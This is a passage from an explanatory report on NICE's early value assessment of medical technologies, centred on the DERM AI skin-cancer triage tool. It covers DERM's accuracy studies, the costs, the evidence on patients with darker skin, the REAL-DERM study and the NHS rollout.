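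Lovell and colleagues worry most about the lack of agreed quality standards for the data. They see no clear consequence for a company that collects poor data, other than a greater risk of rejection at the re-evaluation. NICE can withdraw a recommendation from a company that does not cooperate, but a company can cooperate fully and still produce a bad study. Lovell and colleagues want NICE to set quality standards and agree specific timelines with companies.

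Lovell and colleagues base this worry partly on experience with medicines. They cite two 2024 analyses, one by Pijeira Perez and Hughes of the evidence that followed conditional NICE recommendations, and one by Trigg, Barnish and colleagues on data collection agreements in the Cancer Drugs Fund. They summarise the problems as widespread failure to comply with agreed data requests, studies that left the key uncertainties unresolved, and evidence of very uneven quality. Barnish also co-wrote the Exeter commentary, so the group is partly citing its own work.

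Lovell and colleagues find that early value assessment plans are generally more detailed than the drug agreements about which outcomes to measure and where. But the problems with the drug agreements occurred even though the medicines had a dedicated fund and came from an industry used to running trials. Device companies have less dedicated funding and less trial experience, and device studies have generally been poorly reported.

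### Working out what a study is worth

Lovell and colleagues also suggest that NICE use value-of-information analysis, where practical, to decide whether a study is worth doing. Evidence is valuable in this analysis if it might prevent a wrong decision. Analysts estimate how likely the current decision is to be wrong and how much a wrong decision would cost, then compare the expected saving from the research with its cost.

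Take the hypothetical tool that gains a hospital £200,000 a year if it works and loses £100,000 a year if it does not, with a 40% chance of working. Ignore the set-up costs. Adopting it now has an expected value of

0.4 × £200,000 − 0.6 × £100,000 = £20,000 a year

A hospital that knew the truth would adopt the tool only if it worked. Before learning the answer, it could expect

0.4 × £200,000 = £80,000 a year

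Perfect information is therefore worth £60,000 per hospital per year. If 50 hospitals would use the tool for five years, the total is £15 million, and a study costing £1.1 million could easily be worthwhile. If only three hospitals would use it over the same period, the total is £900,000, so even a perfect study would not be worth the money. Real studies leave some uncertainty, so they are worth less than these figures.

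NICE does not require this analysis. Lovell and colleagues blame a lack of time and expertise for its limited use, although faster methods are now available. The analysis also needs a working economic model that can represent the uncertainty in its inputs, and some early assessments of AI have only a conceptual model. Even a correct analysis would not solve the funding problem. In the 50-hospital example, the NHS gets the £15 million, while the company pays for the study and could lose its market as a result.

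### Re-evaluation

At the end of the period, companies submit their evidence and NICE assesses whether the NHS should use the products routinely. NICE can do this through ordinary HealthTech guidance or a technology appraisal. The choice matters to companies because only an appraisal can bring a duty to fund the product.

A company can submit its evidence early if it thinks it has enough. NICE may still wait for the other companies in the same guidance, or decide that the end of the period is too close to justify an early review. Waiting makes it easier to compare products, but a company that finishes quickly may gain nothing from submitting early.

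Lovell and colleagues reported in 2025 that no early value assessment had completed its evidence collection, and they expected the first reassessments in 2026. It is unclear whether any product had completed a reassessment by December 2026. On 1 May, NICE listed new assessments of AI for radiotherapy planning and for fracture detection as "awaiting development", with no publication date for either. The original radiotherapy guidance dates from 27 September 2023, so a standard three-year period would have ended in September 2026. If NICE started the new assessment then, the result would come in April 2027 at the earliest, based on its typical timings for scoping, assessment, consultation and challenges.

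One possible example of a product completing the whole process came in December. AIAIAI.FYI's *NICE recommends CaRi-Heart AI scan test for chest pain patients in England* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that NICE had recommended a tool that checks CT scans for signs of inflammation around the heart's arteries. The article does not mention an earlier conditional recommendation or an evidence generation period, so it is not good evidence that the tool completed the process.

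## Recommending AI tools on limited evidence

DERM is probably the hardest case that early value assessment has faced, because a hospital can use the software on its own to discharge patients with suspected skin cancer, without a dermatologist or anyone else checking them. By contrast, the prostate software that NICE backed in draft works alongside a radiologist, who can overrule it.

A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, which should give an answer within 28 days. A nurse or healthcare assistant photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. DERM, a product of the London company Skin Analytics, then labels it as a type of cancer, a pre-cancer or a benign lesion, choosing the most serious label if several fit. Patients whose lesion is labelled benign can leave the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. An NHS dermatologist reviews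 the rest. Hospitals can also have a dermatologist check the proposed discharges, a step known as a second read.

The unmet need is a shortage of dermatologists. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Many hospitals already use teledermatology, in which dermatologists look at photographs instead of meeting the patient, but this still takes their time.

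### The refusal and the reversal

In the August 2024 draft guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, NICE's committee initially wanted more research before the NHS paid for DERM from core funds. The company's data showed that DERM caught 95% of melanomas, and the committee pointed out that it could therefore miss 1 in 20. A second read might catch some of these, but would use up the time that DERM should save.

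NICE published 191 comments on the draft, with its replies, in its *Diagnostics Consultation Document*. Skin Analytics objected that dermatologists miss melanomas too, citing a Cochrane review in which they missed 8% in person. NHS England, whose outpatient recovery programme had requested the assessment, asked NICE to allow use while data was collected.

The British Association of Dermatologists was more cautious. It saw huge potential in AI, but no evidence that DERM added anything to a well-established teledermatology service. It wanted substantially more evidence before hospitals dropped the second read, and worried that AI would become an extra cost on every referral.

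On 1 May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for use while further evidence is generated. The reversal came from a resolution panel, after complaints that NICE had not followed its own process, and apparently not from a change of mind by the committee. The panel noted that the committee had found some acceptance among patients and staff, acceptable evidence of benefit, and ways to reduce the risks. It decided that a committee following NICE's 2022 framework would have recommended DERM on those findings, so NICE changed the recommendation.

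The panel may well have read the 2022 rules correctly, since they set a low standard. But the findings the panel relied on included the statement that DERM "would not miss more cancers" than a dermatologist, which the studies were too small to show. When discussing the studies, the committee had agreed only that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, and said it was not certain that the two were equivalent.

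### What the studies found

Sensitivity is the share of cancers a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions it clears. A tool that flagged every patient would have perfect sensitivity but save no time.

The largest dataset, from the company, covers 85,955 lesions that DERM assessed in NHS services between April 2020 and November 2023, but only 27,747 of them had a final outcome and came from hospital use of a recent version. DERM flagged 3,608 of the 3,708 cancers in that group, or 97%. A 2023 paper by Thomas and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 96% to 100% at two NHS trusts.

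Neither figure shows how dermatologists would have done with the same patients. NICE relied on two studies by Marsden and colleagues for that comparison, DERM-003 (2023) and DERM-005 (2024):

| Study | Assessment | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | DERM alone | 96.0% (92.6 to 98.0) | 45.0% |
| DERM-003 | Dermatologist, face to face | 93.8% (90.0 to 96.3) | 77.4% |
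| DERM-005 | DERM alone | 94.0% (84.7 to 98.1) | 73.3% |
| DERM-005 | Teledermatology | 97.0% (88.7 to 99.5) | 71.9% |

DERM found slightly more cancers than the dermatologists in DERM-003 and slightly fewer in DERM-005. The percentages and confidence intervals reported for DERM-005 imply 67 cancers, of which DERM missed four and teledermatology missed two. A co-author told NICE that only seven were melanomas, and that DERM and teledermatology each missed one. The confidence intervals overlap, but with so few cancers the study could not show whether the two methods are equally good or one is better.

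DERM-003 has a different weakness. When nobody had biopsied a lesion, the researchers treated one dermatologist's diagnosis as the truth.

### What it means to find 98% of cancers

Take 10,000 urgent referrals. At NICE's rate of 6%, 600 of these people have cancer. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, gives the company's more recent figure for sensitivity as about 98%, so DERM would miss 12 of the 600. The company also expects the NHS to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early. If DERM discharges 3,300 people, the share of them who are free of cancer is

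(3,300 − 12) ÷ 3,300 = 99.6%

This percentage is high largely because most people on the pathway don't have cancer. Someone who called every lesion benign without looking would be right 94% of the time but would miss all 600 cancers.

One respondent to the consultation pointed out that the 6% excludes basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. Unity Insights and the University of Surrey, which evaluated DERM for the government and NHS England, found a rate of 8.2% with basal cell carcinoma included. At that rate, DERM would miss about 16 of 820 cancers, and 99.5% of the people it discharged would be free of cancer.

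Whether 12 is good or bad depends on how many cancers usual care would have missed in the same patients. The results of the two comparative studies differ widely. If the DERM-005 rates applied to the 600 cancers, DERM would miss 36, twice as many as teledermatology (18). At the DERM-003 rates, DERM would miss 24, about a third fewer than face-to-face dermatologists (37).

Other research does not settle the question. Skin Analytics cited two reviews that put the sensitivity of teledermatology at 84.2% and 94.9%, which would mean 95 or 31 missed cancers out of 600. The Surrey and Unity evaluators thought it "highly unfair" to penalise a new technology because the evidence on current practice is poor. The complaint is reasonable from the company's point of view, but it does not help patients judge which service is safer.

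Counts from individual hospitals can also mislead. A healthcare professional at one trust told NICE that DERM had missed six cancers or early melanomas since April 2022, while staff had noted 18 missed or delayed diagnoses on other pathways in eight months. The professional, who called the comparison anecdotal, reported more than 12,000 patients on the DERM pathway but gave no total for the others.

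### The conditions and the price

Hospitals can use DERM within a teledermatology service for three years, under the usual conditions on evidence and approvals. To reduce the risk of missed cancers, NICE also calls for regular monitoring and for a healthcare professional to review every case involving black or brown skin. For other patients, a second read is an option "when necessary".

Skin Analytics is mainly responsible for monitoring DERM. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025), hospitals do not have to monitor its performance or collect extra evidence unless they agree with the company to do so. This is convenient for hospitals, but it means that the safety data come from the seller. Unity and Surrey confirmed the performance figures in the company's quarterly reports, which is some reassurance.

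NHS England added its own advice in *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Patients should give informed consent before DERM analyses their images. A hospital new to DERM should consider starting with a second read for everyone, and can drop it "once there is local confidence" in how the service works. People with black or brown skin should get a second read throughout the three years.

DERM costs £30 per referral. A virtual review by NHS staff adds £8.20, and a second read by the company's dermatologist adds £17. DERM with the NHS review costs £38.20, or £35.90 if the hospital gives the company its biopsy results. One healthcare professional asked whether the NHS had sold this data for too little.

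If DERM discharges a third of patients, the NHS pays about £91 for each discharge. Second reads make this much more expensive. In the Unity and Surrey evaluation, second readers overturned 36% of the proposed discharges. If the company reads all 3,300 proposed discharges in the example above and overturns the same share, the cost per remaining discharge is

(10,000 × £30 + 3,300 × £17) ÷ (3,300 × 0.64) = about £169

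The evaluators found seven cancers among the 754 cases that second readers sent back, or about one in 108. So the second read catches cancers, but it removes a large part of the saving.

The company's economic model suggests that DERM could be cost-effective compared with face-to-face appointments. The comparison with teledermatology is much less certain, because estimates of teledermatology's specificity range from 35% to 84.3%. The lower the specificity, the more harmless lesions dermatologists send for further assessment and the more work DERM can save, with little to save at the high end. NHS England replied that DERM doesn't need to be cheaper, because hospitals cannot hire the extra dermatologists. This is a fair point about staffing, but the NHS would still have to pay for DERM.

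### People with black or brown skin

The studies included very few people with dark skin. Nobody in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of people in DERM-005 did. Skin Analytics reported that DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions in people with the two darkest skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale and had caught all 27 cancers among them. This is encouraging, but a tool that misses one cancer in ten would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time.

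Skin cancer is rare in Black and Asian patients, who account for less than 0.5% of UK diagnoses, so the evidence will accumulate slowly. The company argued that excluding them from DERM pathways would worsen existing inequalities, because they are less likely than white patients to have their cancer diagnosed through the urgent route. NICE's condition is a sensible compromise because these patients can still use the service and a professional checks the result.

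### Do patients benefit?

Correctly discharging one patient helps others only if the hospital uses the saved time to see them. NICE's external assessment group estimated that DERM could roughly halve referrals to a dermatologist among eligible lesions, but about a quarter of lesions are not eligible, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles. Clinical experts also worried that people with painful conditions other than cancer could be discharged and sent to the back of the routine queue, when an urgent appointment might have given them a diagnosis and treatment advice.

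The evidence from hospitals is mixed. One trust reported 10% fewer biopsies after it added DERM to its teledermatology service, while a clinician elsewhere thought biopsies had probably increased because DERM flagged harmless lesions as suspicious. Unity and Surrey could not tell whether patients got a diagnosis sooner, because the hospitals' data had too many gaps.

Waiting for better evidence could also delay cancer treatment. In 2023/24, according to NHS England, 120,000 people on the urgent pathway waited more than 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out. Skin Analytics told NICE that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, another potentially dangerous skin cancer, are found outside the urgent pathway, where people may wait up to a year. The best argument for early use is that DERM could lead to earlier treatment even for cancers it never assesses, if hospitals use the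 time it saves to shorten those waits.

Patients disagree about DERM. The committee's lay members preferred face-to-face assessment and worried about AI working without a human check. One respondent would rather have DERM within a week than wait six weeks for an appointment, and another, whose partner had died of melanoma, was disappointed by the delay. The 21 patients the evaluators interviewed were highly satisfied, especially with the speed of the service. However, staff had generally told patients that a dermatologist would look at their images too, so the interviews are weak evidence that people accept DERM working alone.

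### Changing the evidence requirements

NICE revised the guidance on 17 March 2026. Its main change was to move the comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology from "essential" to supporting evidence in the evidence generation plan. The committee can recommend DERM for routine use only if the company addresses the essential gaps, so a recommendation no longer requires better evidence on whether DERM or teledermatology misses more cancers.

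Two evidence gaps remain essential: DERM's effect on workload, costs and the care pathway, and its accuracy in people with the two darkest skin types. NICE says there is already "good indirect evidence" on the accuracy comparison, which may explain why it now gives that comparison less weight, but it is hard to see why it should when the comparison is based on so few cancers. A rival product that arrives during the three years would still need evidence of its own accuracy, which the same plan calls essential.

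Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes a study that may still provide this comparison. NHS England commissioned the study, and the Office for Life Sciences is paying for it. NHS and university researchers will analyse the records of at least 200,000 adults at up to 16 trusts, half from services that use DERM and half from services that don't. One of the three main questions is whether DERM identifies cancers as safely as current care. Skin Analytics has no say in how the researchers interpret the results.

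The study is probably large enough to answer this question. Suppose both methods find 95% of cancers, and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that DERM's detection rate is no more than two percentage points lower, at a one-sided 5% significance level. Each group would need about 1,470 cancers, or roughly 24,500 referrals at the 6% rate. REAL-DERM should have four times as many.

Even a large dataset has limitations. Hospitals do not biopsy the people they discharge, so a missed cancer appears in the records only if someone finds it later. Trusts that chose DERM may also differ from those that did not. If 3.5% of the 100,000 DERM patients have the darkest skin types, and their cancer rate matches the one in the company's data, this group would include only about 48 cancers. Even if DERM detected all 48, its true miss rate could still be one in 20.

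REAL-DERM was still being set up in August 2026, more than a year into the three-year period. It uses records that hospitals keep anyway, so a late start harms it less than it would harm a trial.

Software updates are another difficulty. DERM does not learn during use, but the company periodically releases new versions, so a study may combine results from several of them. NHS England sees this as an opportunity to compare versions. NICE wants the company to report which version it tested and how it will monitor the effect of updates. This information helps only if researchers analyse each version separately, which leaves fewer cancers for assessing each one.

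### The rollout to 18 trusts

In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced that DERM would go live at all 18 NHS trusts in South East England from that autumn. Stanciuc reports that the rollout will last three years and cover another 9 million people, and that 25 trusts in England already used the software. The company's modelling suggests DERM will free 13,500 consultant hours a year in the region. The announcement gives two figures for the share of urgent referrals that the NHS could discharge early, up to a third in one place and up to 40% in another.

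Wide use provides data that a small trial cannot, especially on rare cancers and ordinary working conditions, but it leaves fewer trusts to compare against. By April 2026, five of the six acute trusts in one region were using the AI pathway, according to NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Supporting faster diagnosis in dermatology through AI*. REAL-DERM needs at most eight trusts without DERM, so enough are still available, but they may become less typical as more hospitals adopt the software. Starting the South East trusts in random order would allow a much fairer comparison, because trusts still waiting could serve as controls.

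Lovell and colleagues' worry that early use moves financial risk from companies to NHS patients also applies to DERM. NICE estimates about 720,000 urgent skin referrals in 2024 to 2025, and that DERM is unsuitable for around a quarter of lesions. Using it for the rest would cost about £16 million a year at £30 each. If it brought no savings or health benefits, the NHS would lose the roughly 800 QALYs that money could have bought at £20,000 each. Skin Analytics would keep its fees, and the government is already paying for the main study.

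The risk is smaller than for many devices, though. The NHS pays for DERM per referral, and many areas are setting up teledermatology anyway, so hospitals should lose little money if they stop using it. On the early-use calculation, this means DERM is worth trying at a lower chance of success. NICE has also refused some AI tools at this stage. It held back two of the seven prostate products in its draft, and it limited AI for chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer to research.

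NICE may find it harder to refuse DERM at the second decision. The evidence generation period ends in May 2028, but the South East rollout runs until autumn 2029. According to the NHS 10-Year Plan, as quoted in Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, AI triage is already expected to become standard practice "subject to NICE approval".
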